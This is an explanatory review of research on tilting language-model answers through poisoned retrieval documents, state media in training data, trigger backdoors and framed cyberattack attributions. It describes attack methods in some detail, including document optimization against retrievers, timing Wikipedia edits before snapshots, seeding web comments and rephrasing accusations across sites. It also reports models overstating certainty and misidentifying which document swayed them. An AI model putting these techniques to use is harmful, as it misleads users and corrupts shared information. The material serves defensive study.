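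The experiment covered 30 controversial topics in a database of about 500,000 documents, with 3 to 10 poisoned documents and a system that retrieved only three documents at a time. Against Contriever, a widely used retriever, the attack turned Llama 3's answer on 53% of topics in either direction. Against the much newer Qwen3-Embedding-4B, it succeeded on 30% of topics when the target was "for" and 40% when it was "against". Some of these changes are due to chance, since the opinion changed in 7% to 10% of cases when the researchers put the same question to an unattacked system twice.

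The test is so small that each topic counts for more than three percentage points, so modest differences mean little. The "for" result against Contriever appears as 53% in one comparison and 63% in another, a difference of three topics.

Copying the retriever helped only modestly. In the "for" test against Contriever, the attack succeeded on 53% of topics when the attackers prepared their text with the trained copy, and on 43% when they used an ordinary public model built without any information about the target. Keeping a retriever secret therefore gives a company only limited protection. The simpler method from PoisonedRAG, which puts the question itself at the start of the document, worked about as well as *FlippedRAG* overall, but spam filters easily spot the repetition.

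*Topic-FlipRAG* extends the idea from one question to a whole topic. Someone curious about binge-watching might ask whether it is addictive or relaxing, then what people think of the trend, and a document promoted for the first question might not be retrieved for the second. The researchers had GPT-4o generate about 40 questions a user might ask on each topic and removed those that were too similar. The attack aims to make the same few documents rank well for all the remaining questions.

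The attack works in two stages. In the first, a language model lists the points that matter across the whole set of questions and makes small edits to a target document to add the points it lacks. After each round of edits, the model checks that the document still resembles the original and still takes the attacker's side. Without the check on which side it takes, the documents drifted toward neutral. In the second stage, the attacker adds a short piece of text chosen to raise the document's rank for all the questions together.

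The attack has a strong effect only when both stages are used. In one set of tests with Llama 3.1, the full attack changed answers by 0.37 points more than the background variation, on a scale from 0 to 2. The edits alone produced a change of 0.10 and the ranking text alone 0.12, so the combined effect was more than the sum of the two. The full attack also raised the proportion of top-three documents on the attacker's side from 43% to 70%.

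Across all topics the effect was smaller, about 0.25 points above background. If every change were a single step, such as from neutral to "for", that would amount to one answer in four. The researchers had edited the five least relevant documents on the attacker's side, which made the task harder. When they instead edited the five most relevant ones, as a real attacker presumably would, the 0.37 figure rose to 0.44.

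### What each attack requires

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | What the attacker needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAG's selective facts | The retriever's internal workings | Add passages that a trigger in the question activates |
| *FlippedRAG* | The target question, and which documents the system retrieves | Query the system many times and alter a few documents |
| *Topic-FlipRAG* | The likely questions on a topic, and which documents the system retrieves | Alter a few documents |
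| Wu and Saxena | The target question | Publish new passages |
| Yang and colleagues | The topic | Publish new passages |

Altering a document can be as easy as publishing one, because on the open web someone who can't edit a page can post an altered copy elsewhere. The copy wouldn't have the original website's reputation, but none of these experiments gave the retriever any information about reputation, so they don't measure how much this would weaken the attack.

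It is also not hard to find out which documents a system retrieves. A chatbot that cites its sources shows many of them to every user, so an attacker doesn't need to trick it into repeating their text.

Attackers with less access have less control. Wu and Saxena's attacker writes without having seen the ordinary passages, so some of the attacking passages end up no more relevant or slanted than the ordinary ones. This weakens the attack but also makes it harder to filter, because a strict filter would also remove good documents.

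### How a model chooses between documents that disagree

An attacker who plants only some of the documents the system retrieves depends on how the model handles conflicts between them. Repetition is the influence with the most evidence behind it. When Schuster and colleagues repeated a social media user's claim that conflicted with a government agency's, the second copy shifted the models' preference toward the user's claim by 30 percentage points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user raised the shift only to 34 points, so nearly all of the effect came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second source.

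Telling the models to weigh the sources' credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but in most cases it didn't restore the models' original preference for the government.

In Naphade's experiments with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases of a single document when the model received only one or two, but paraphrases were more persuasive in longer lists. When the model started with one document on each side, additional paraphrases lost much of their persuasiveness, while different documents lost less. Results were less consistent in smaller models. An attacker who fills the list with paraphrases of a single article therefore does best when nothing else on the list disagrees.

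Paraphrases also seem to shift answers without improving them. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) describes another study from the same year in which duplicates and paraphrases barely improved accuracy, while diverse documents improved it a great deal.

Source labels also affect answers. Besides generally preferring institutions to individuals, all 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested tended to favor newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The preference for popular accounts is more worrying because an attacker can buy followers far more easily than a government letterhead. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

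Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict which ones it will side with. Schuster and colleagues compared the source a model called more credible with the source it sided with when sources conflicted. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model showed a clear preference both times, but for opposite sources.

A label can protect an answer only if the model receives it. Yang and colleagues gave their models only the body of each document, without the title, and Naphade removed web addresses and dates. The models in those studies couldn't have discounted a passage because it came from an anonymous blog. Chatbots that search the web often receive the site's name, so these experiments may overstate how easily an unknown website can tilt an answer.

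The order of the documents had a small effect. With one document on each side, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the supporting document came first. Retrieval systems often list documents by rank, so an attacker whose document ranks first may get this advantage without extra effort, but keeping the other documents off the list has a much larger effect.

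The evidence on apparent relevance is older and less direct. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which models preferred the more relevant of two conflicting passages. They also cite work from 2024 showing that models favor passages that agree with what they learned in training, and passages written by a language model. If these preferences persist, an attacker who tunes text to match a question would make the retriever more likely to select it and the model more likely to favor it. Machine-written text would also have an edge over human writing.

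The studies disagree about whether model size matters. Naphade measured how far documents moved the probability that a model would answer "yes". Across ten Llama and Qwen models, the fitted curve falls from a shift of about 18 percentage points at one billion parameters to about 12 points at 70 billion, though individual models varied widely. Wu and Saxena found no such difference among their three models. This may be because Naphade's models had to choose yes or no, which lets a strong prior belief decide the answer, while Wu and Saxena's wrote free text from the passages they were given, which leaves less room for a model's own opinion, whatever its size.

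Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help in Naphade's tests, changing the probabilities by less than half a percentage point. The models recognized that documents conflicted in about 90% of cases, but they correctly labeled which side each document took only 76% of the time. They did especially badly when nearly all the documents took the same side, which is the situation a successful attack creates.

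Users also can't rely on the model to identify which document swayed its answer. Naphade asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of questions. Random guessing would have been right on about 11%, since each question had about nine documents.

### Small collections, known questions and closed questions

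All of these attacks faced far fewer competing documents than they would on the web. Wu and Saxena's main collection had fewer than 5,000 pages, and even the 500,000 documents in *FlippedRAG* are a tiny fraction of what a search engine covers. The number of good documents on the topic matters more than the total, but that was small too. Seven passages made up 19% of the arguments on a typical topic in Yang and colleagues' collection because there were only about 35 others. To reach the same share of a topic with 10,000 pages, an attacker would need to add more than 2,300. A skilled attacker could use fewer by making them outrank the rest, as *FlippedRAG* does, but nobody has shown how well that advantage holds up as the number of competing documents grows.

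Most of the attackers also knew the questions in advance. Wu and Saxena wrote passages for each question, and *Topic-FlipRAG* measured success on the same set of questions it had optimized its documents for. Real users phrase questions in ways nobody predicted. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing such questions, because they prepared passages for each topic and asked five different questions about it. Their results suggest that one-sided documents can tilt answers to questions the attacker never saw, at least when those questions are close to the topic.

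The attacks also weaken when a question leaves little room for disagreement. Wu and Saxena tested their attacks on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, after rewriting some of them to be more open. A question about whether two film directors had the same nationality became one about how their backgrounds had shaped their films. Between 20% and 24% of the attack passages were relevant but had no consistent lean, compared with about 2% on the more controversial questions, and the answers shifted less. On a third set, taken from Reddit discussions, 29% to 37% of the passages were relevant but had no consistent lean. The Reddit results are harder to compare because the attack passages were also a much smaller share of the documents.

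Wu and Saxena infer that topics with a strong factual consensus are harder to attack, since it is hard to depart far from the mainstream view and stay accurate. That seems right for the boiling point of water, but their own list of contested topics includes vaccine safety, and their HPV vaccine example shows a tilted answer despite an established safety record. Expert agreement doesn't protect an answer if an attacker can find enough true statements that point the other way. Most medical treatments have plenty of these, because nearly all treatments have side effects.

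## Tilting a model through its training data

Deleting poisoned pages from a retrieval database stops them from biasing later answers. Once a model has trained on a page, deleting the page doesn't remove the bias, because training has already changed the model's weights. The bias then appears even with web search switched off, when the chatbot has no document to show the user.

### How repetition becomes a lean

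A model predicts its training text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty.

Suppose many texts contain the words "a higher minimum wage mostly", and a fraction *f* of them continue with "helps" while the rest continue with "hurts". If the model gives "helps" a probability of *p* and "hurts" the remaining 1 − *p*, its average penalty is

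$$L(p)=-f\log p-(1-f)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest when *p* = *f*. Training therefore pushes the model toward the frequencies in its text. With 50 texts on each side, "helps" gets a probability of 50%. If an attacker adds 50 more texts that continue with "hurts", it falls to 33%. The formula has no term for truth, or for how many different people wrote the texts.

In real training, a model uses the same weights for all text, so training on one sentence also changes the probabilities of sentences with similar meanings. A lean that comes from news reports can therefore appear in the answer to a question that no report addressed. The shared weights also make a lean very hard to trace, because each document changes a huge number of weights by tiny amounts and the model contains no record of which document changed what. If a user asks a chatbot for its source, it can at best search for a page that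 agrees with the answer.

### Chinese state news in training data

The fullest evidence that this happens to commercial models comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*. In six linked studies, five of them on China, they examined state-coordinated media, meaning news content that a government writes, scripts or directs. They had 530,694 newspaper articles that they could trace to central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

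They first searched for this text in CulturaX, a public training dataset with about 189 million Chinese-language documents. Their software compared the five-word sequences in each pair of documents and counted a match when the cosine similarity was at least 0.2. Two texts of equal length would have to share roughly a fifth of their sequences to match. The threshold is fairly low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, but people who read matched pairs generally suspected copying.

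About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched, depending on the name. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

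Companies rarely disclose what they train on, so finding state news in a public dataset doesn't prove that any commercial model learned from it. Waight and colleagues therefore tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models for memorization. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about as many that were typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its output closely matched the last ten.

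The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary ones. The researchers found that the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, which suggests that the models didn't complete them just because political slogans are easy to guess. A model is unlikely to produce the right ten words by chance, so this is good evidence that the models trained on the text, but not that the text changed their answers to political questions.

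### An experiment with added training

Only one of the six studies changed what a model trained on. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training. They continued its training on up to 64,000 Chinese documents of one kind:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled news media, similar in topic, year and length
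- general web text of similar length, without any state-coordinated articles

The researchers saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 documents and gave each copy the same further training in following English instructions. Each copy then answered 144 questions about China. For each question, GPT-4o compared the copy's answer with that of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training, and picked the one more favorable to the Chinese government.

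If the added documents had no effect, the retrained model would win about half the comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost 80% of them when the questions were in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also raised the win rate, but less. Since the unscripted articles covered similar events and also came from state-controlled media, the difference between the two kinds of news suggests that the scripting itself had an effect.

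When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the model trained on general web text both answered yes. The model trained on unscripted news answered no and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news called China a democracy.

The win rate counts how often an answer was more favorable, not by how much. A model that became very slightly more favorable about everything could win 80% of the comparisons, so the win rate isn't comparable with a stance score.

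The lean also spread to other languages, including English. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and weaker in Korean, which matches the order of how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. A lean that enters through one language is therefore likely to be strongest in that language, a prediction the next studies tested.

The experiment shows cause and effect, but in one small model under unusual conditions. The added documents were all of one kind, whereas a commercial model's training data would mix state news with everything else. They also came at the end of pre-training, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, but they acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

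### The same question in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a company's models, so Waight and colleagues compared the models' answers to the same question in Chinese and in English. They translated answers so that each pair was in one language, which hid the original language from the nine research assistants grading them. The assistants then chose the answer in each pair that was more favorable to its subject.

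For GPT-3.5's answers about China, they chose the one originally in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. These control questions rule out the possibility that the model is just more positive about everything in Chinese.

The researchers then used language models as judges to cover more models and countries. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favorable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, so the effect was stronger in each company's larger model. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but they showed no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Correcting the judges' errors with a sample of human labels barely changed the results.

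These questions came from researchers, and real users might ask different ones. The fifth study therefore used 822 questions people had asked ChatGPT in Chinese and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The answers leaned the same way. In a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a work document, and 30% sought information or opinions. Bias in a model can therefore reach people who have never used a chatbot, through text that its users hand in or circulate.

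The experimenters in these audits varied the language of the question, so they can be confident that it affects the answer, but the link from state media to the answers is correlational because they didn't control the training data. Chinese writers who have never seen a government script may also write more warmly about China than English speakers do, and developers may have put more work into balancing answers in English. Censorship could also contribute by removing criticism from the Chinese web before anyone collects it. The Llama experiment didn't test this, since it only measured the effect of adding favorable text.

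A developer's choices may have a larger effect than the web does. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the press tilts models through their training text, the effect should appear in other countries too. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Iceland, that each have at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Most of what a model learns in such a language about the country's politics probably comes from the country's own media. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the answers with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

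The local-language answer was more likely to be the more favorable of the two in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answer was slightly more critical. The pattern held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It didn't appear in questions about the United States and China, so the models weren't simply more positive in certain languages.

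This result is also correlational, and 37 countries is a small sample. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways that could affect a model, such as wealth and how much people publish online. But explanations specific to China, such as the attitudes of Chinese writers, don't easily account for a pattern across so many unrelated languages.

Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is conclusive, but argue that state media control explains the results of all six studies together better than anything else. They seem right about the direction of the effect. Its size in commercial models is unknown, because nobody has compared a commercial model with a version trained without state news.

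The main tests used models from 2023 to 2025. On the project's website, the researchers replicated the memorization, two-language and 37-country results with the newest models available at publication in 2026. They believe the influence so far has been unintentional. The articles were written for newspaper readers, so whether they count as an attack depends on the definition. But anyone who publishes in bulk for models to read, as the Pravda network does, could use the same mechanism.

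### State media from 136 countries

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) used a much larger dataset to show how much state media is in the training data of other languages. The researchers extracted every page from known state media sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large public collections of web text for training models, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages.

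The researchers define state media much more broadly than state-coordinated media. Their definition includes broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and they labeled each outlet as independent or controlled.

The 118 million also include many copies. FineWeb combines dozens of separate crawls of the web and removes duplicates only within each crawl. Counting each web address once leaves 58 million articles. In English the total falls from 79 million to 21 million, so the average English article appears almost four times. FineWeb's developers kept the copies because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. Repetition shifts a model's probabilities, so stable pages that stay online for years have an advantage.

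State media is a small part of English web text, falling from 0.36% of pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. The share of those pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93% over the same period. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets therefore rose modestly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the recent drop to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more than controlled ones. Waight and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which state-owned outlets often have no paywall because they don't depend on subscribers.

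Part of the rise in the controlled share comes from the labels used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. Those labels were the first to put the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, in the controlled group. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share rose from 33% to 82%.

State media makes up far more of the text in some smaller languages:

| Language | State media as a share of web pages | Part of that from controlled outlets |
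|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Chinese figure is far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, but Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. Only 12% of Waight and colleagues' matches were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which is close to the Chinese figure. The agreement is partly luck, since the datasets and outlets differ, but it suggests that counting by web address misses most of the copies.

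Sources that make up a small share of the web can still dominate one subject. Li and colleagues broke Russian and Ukrainian state news into factual statements and grouped these by topic. Russia's state-controlled outlets had published 215,984 articles in English, and Ukraine's had published 4,066. On most topics about Crimea, 95% to 99% of the statements came from the Russian side. Russian articles described the peninsula as having "rejoined Russia", whereas Ukrainian ones described an annexation. A model's training text on Crimea also includes private newspapers and encyclopedias, so as a whole it is much less lopsided.

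Li and colleagues tested retrieval rather than training a model on the articles. They asked 720 questions about who owns 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. In one setup, the system retrieved only state media from the country whose language the question used, as might happen when one government's outlets dominate a language. In another, it retrieved from the combined state media of all the claimants.

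Retrieving from a single country's media moved answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English and therefore aimed at foreigners. Llama 3.1 and Command-R, an open model from Cohere, gave especially divided answers, agreeing with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. Li and colleagues can't tell whether the English articles were more partisan or the models were more easily swayed by English text.

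Retrieving from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, which fits Naphade's finding that models' answers shift less when documents disagree. But it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, and the researchers use that agreement to measure factuality. This measure favors systems that retrieve from Wikipedia, since they will naturally agree with it. The four models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may weigh partisan sources differently.

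### Wikipedia snapshots and web comments

A government can afford to run newspapers for decades, but researchers have looked for cheaper ways to place text where developers will collect it. The classic method exploits the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. Because the schedule is regular, an attacker can estimate when the copying process will reach a page and edit it shortly before, which leaves volunteers little time to undo the change.

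In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a model's training data an attacker could alter through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model. If an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, as Carlini and colleagues had estimated, that would affect up to 0.27% of OLMo's training data.

The same attack reaches a smaller share of a newer dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent successor to OLMo's original data. Altering 6.5% of those Wikipedia documents would poison about 0.004% of all documents in the dataset.

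Graf and colleagues studied comment sections instead, which let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. They multiplied three probabilities to estimate the chance that a comment on a random web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. When they replaced real comments with poisoned ones in saved copies of those pages, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those, 5.5% passed the filters for removing low-quality pages. The product is about 0.13%, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

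The real number is probably higher, because the researchers posted nothing on live sites, where many moderators would delete such comments. However, the poisoned comments passed the filters about as often as ordinary ones. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training text. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Opinions survive rewriting because they look like content the rewriter is supposed to keep.

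### How much poison an opinion needs

The number 250 comes from the best-known result on training-data poisoning, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). In this joint project, the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

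One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested. The largest models were still vulnerable, even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text.

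The trigger result does not show that 250 articles could change a model's opinion on the minimum wage. The trigger is a phrase that practically never occurs in clean text, so every document that contains it trains the model toward the same output. In the formula above, *f* is 100% regardless of the dataset's size. "Minimum wage", by contrast, appears in a vast number of documents with conflicting views. If 10,000 documents split evenly, 250 more on one side raise that side's share from 50% to 51.2%. If only 20 documents exist on a topic, the same 250 raise it to 96%, so data voids are vulnerable in training as well as in retrieval.

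A trigger affects only people who type it, so a model that passes every normal test may still contain one. But an attacker who wants to change opinions needs the model to give slanted answers to everyone, however they phrase the question.

Earlier attacks on sentiment were partway between the two. The trigger for a spinned model, for example, can be the name of a person or company. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues, in which as few as 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Those examples went into the instruction-training data, which is much smaller than pre-training data but which developers check more carefully.

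Tests that planted beliefs without a trigger used much more poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to prefer one product over another, such as HP printers over Epson ones, or to give a false answer to a factual comparison. Each poisoned document was an imaginary conversation in which a user asked for a comparison and the assistant favored the attacker's choice. The models then showed the same bias on questions that weren't in their training data, and one answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

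Graf and colleagues taught smaller models to favor one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They also tried plainer formats that wouldn't stand out as chatbot conversations, and these too shifted the models toward the attacker's choice.

| Test | What the poison taught | Amount of poison |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, or 420,000 tokens |
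| Zhang and colleagues | Preferences and false comparisons | 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preference for a company | 0.001% to 0.1%, or about 520,000 to 52 million tokens |

Zhang and colleagues didn't test smaller amounts for beliefs, so 100 million tokens isn't a known minimum. Results from Graf and colleagues suggest that the effect on opinions depends on the share of poisoned documents rather than only on their number. They kept the share constant, so their largest models were trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as their smallest. If only the number mattered, the largest models should have shifted much more, but before instruction training the effect was about the same at every size. Another possible explanation is that even the smallest amounts had already produced nearly the full effect.

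Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) found a similar effect with plain facts in *Layer of Truth*. They continued training Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the fraction of the text that was false. With 10% false text, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. With 50%, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and with 90% or more, over 55% of the time. Roughly 30% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the rest, about 10% were false when 10% of the text was false, and a little over 40% were false when 50% of it was.

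These figures are close to what would result if a model gave each answer as often as it appeared in its training text. But the text covered only the 52 facts, so the experiment tested concentrated repetition rather than a few lies in a large dataset. The models had also learned the true answers beforehand. On a contested question, a model would usually have no such firm answer to overcome, so a smaller share of one-sided text might be enough to tilt its answers.

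### What later training removes

Later training on instructions and human preferences can weaken what a model learned from the web. Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through both kinds of training. The planted beliefs and the trigger for gibberish output persisted, but a trigger meant to make the model obey harmful requests did not. Safety training directly opposes harmful answers, while ordinary instruction training contains little about the merits of printers. A bias is more likely to survive if later training never covers its subject.

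Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect at the end, which is a lenient standard. Graf and colleagues measured how much of the effect survived instruction training. About 40% remained in their smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in their largest models, which had roughly a billion. If that trend continues, very large models might lose nearly all of a planted preference, but the models tested were tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold.

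Further pre-training on clean text also weakens poisoning. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, a trigger that made a model switch from English to German slowly lost its effect during such training, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. A batch of documents published once therefore loses some of its effect as developers add newer text, but a state news agency publishes every day, so each new crawl brings in fresh copies of its message.

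## Steering who gets the blame or the credit

Questions of attribution, such as who broke into a company's network or who wrote a poem, usually have a true answer. This makes them different from questions like the minimum wage, where people can disagree without any of them being wrong about the facts. Attribution can still be hard to protect from manipulation, because the evidence is often indirect and the people who hold it may disagree or keep it secret.

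Cyberattacks are the best-studied case, partly because security companies already use language models to help analyze them. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes the investigation of the 2020 SolarWinds attack, which used a company's software updates to reach US government agencies. Investigators compared the malicious code with older samples, studied the internet domains that controlled it, and looked at how the intruders behaved and whom they targeted. Together, these clues pointed to APT29, a Russian state-backed group, but they were indirect, and another group could have imitated some of them.

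A chatbot usually can't inspect infected computers or question witnesses. It has only what other people have published, so a few confident reports can lead it to treat the question of who was responsible as settled while investigators are still working on it.

### An invented attack on a port

Suppose hackers shut down a port's cranes for two days. Two security companies investigate separately, and each writes that group A "may" be responsible. Someone who wants group B to take the blame then publishes a post stating as fact that B did it, and three news sites reprint the post. When a user asks a chatbot who attacked the port, it retrieves all six pages, four naming B and two naming A, and answers that B carried out the attack.

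A short calculation shows how much the reprints matter. Assume that A and B are the only suspects and equally likely at the start. Assume also that a firm report against B is three times as likely to appear if B is guilty as if A is, and that a cautious report against A is twice as likely to appear if A is guilty. The effects of independent reports multiply, so the odds of B against A are

$$\frac{3^4}{2^2}=\frac{81}{4}\ \text{if the four reports are independent,}\qquad \frac{3}{2^2}=\frac{3}{4}\ \text{if three are copies.}$$

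B is about 95% likely to be guilty in the first case, but in the second A is the more likely culprit, at 57%. The reprints add no evidence because the news sites would have copied the post whoever was guilty. Even the remaining factor of three gives too much weight to a post whose author set out to frame B.

A language model makes the same mistake if it treats every page that agrees as new evidence, even though it doesn't do this calculation. If the system keeps only five pages and the four against B rank highest, the model also doesn't receive one of the two real investigations.

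### Copies that pass for confirmation

Copied news is so common that four matching reports wouldn't look suspicious. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the full collection, including many matching copies. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or licensed content.

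The researchers then tested whether models treat copies of a claim as confirmation of it. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge to check them against, and asked four models whether each claim was true.

| Model | Accepted after one report | After three copies from different outlets | After three copies with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
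| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Copies had a very large effect on the two small models, while the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after a single report, so copies had little room to increase its acceptance rate. The increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro was small and could be due to chance, but the model accepted every false claim when the three reports were worded differently. An attacker could therefore get it to accept an accusation by using a language model to rephrase the accusation for each site.

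Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to the note looks better than it is. With the note, it also rejected every true claim about invented people, and it rejected claims that it would often have accepted from one unlabeled report. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to reject the claim altogether, since a model counting sources would have treated three copies like one report.

The number of outlets mattered too. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Schuster and colleagues saw almost no such difference, perhaps because their models had to choose between two conflicting tables rather than judge a single claim. More copies didn't always help the attacker, since both small models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

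For many attacks, the right answer is that nobody knows yet, and copies of a report make models less likely to say so. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, phi4 chose it for 68% of claims after one report but 4% after three copies. Schuster and colleagues offered 13 models a "can't be answered" option when two named sources contradicted each other. Only one model gave that option a probability above 50%, and seven gave it less than 5%.

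*How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) also found that extra copies of a text do little to improve accuracy, but accuracy doesn't measure how readily a model accepts a claim.

### How "may" becomes "did"

Language models also tend to change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge whether each new version sounded more or less certain. One X-ray report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual gap behind the breastbone, but the rewrite stated that the disease was the cause.

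When the models rewrote scientific findings as newspaper copy, they changed the level of certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. Journalists writing about the same findings changed it in 24%, though they may have had different goals and more context. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When they summarized or otherwise rewrote whole research abstracts, they changed certainty less often, but raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it.

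Not every model shows this tendency. In the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of cases and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. An instruction to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still differed from the original in certainty.

Repeated rewriting can make a claim sound increasingly certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An accusation may be rewritten several times as it passes from a blog to a news site and then to a chatbot's summary.

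In the port example, dropping the hedges from the two cautious reports would strengthen the case against A, because "may be A" would become "A did it". The risk to B arises earlier, since a tentative remark that some of the code resembles B's could be turned into an accusation before the chatbot retrieves it. The chatbot's summary can then leave out that investigators disagreed. Belem and colleagues didn't test threat reports, so their percentages may not apply to such accusations.

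### Where threat-intelligence systems go wrong

Cyber threat intelligence is the collection and analysis of information about attacks and the groups behind them. Analysts draw on company reports, databases and social media, and increasingly use language models to combine them. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested general models such as GPT-5 and specialized security models on this work. They sorted the failures into 15 types, with people reviewing the cases on which the sorting software was inconsistent. Four of these types are especially relevant to a planted accusation:

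| Weakness | How it misleads a model | General models | Specialized models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-mention | Names that appear in the same report look connected | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Deliberately reused indicators | An attacker leaves traces, such as internet addresses, that fit an earlier attack | 2.8% | 0.9% |
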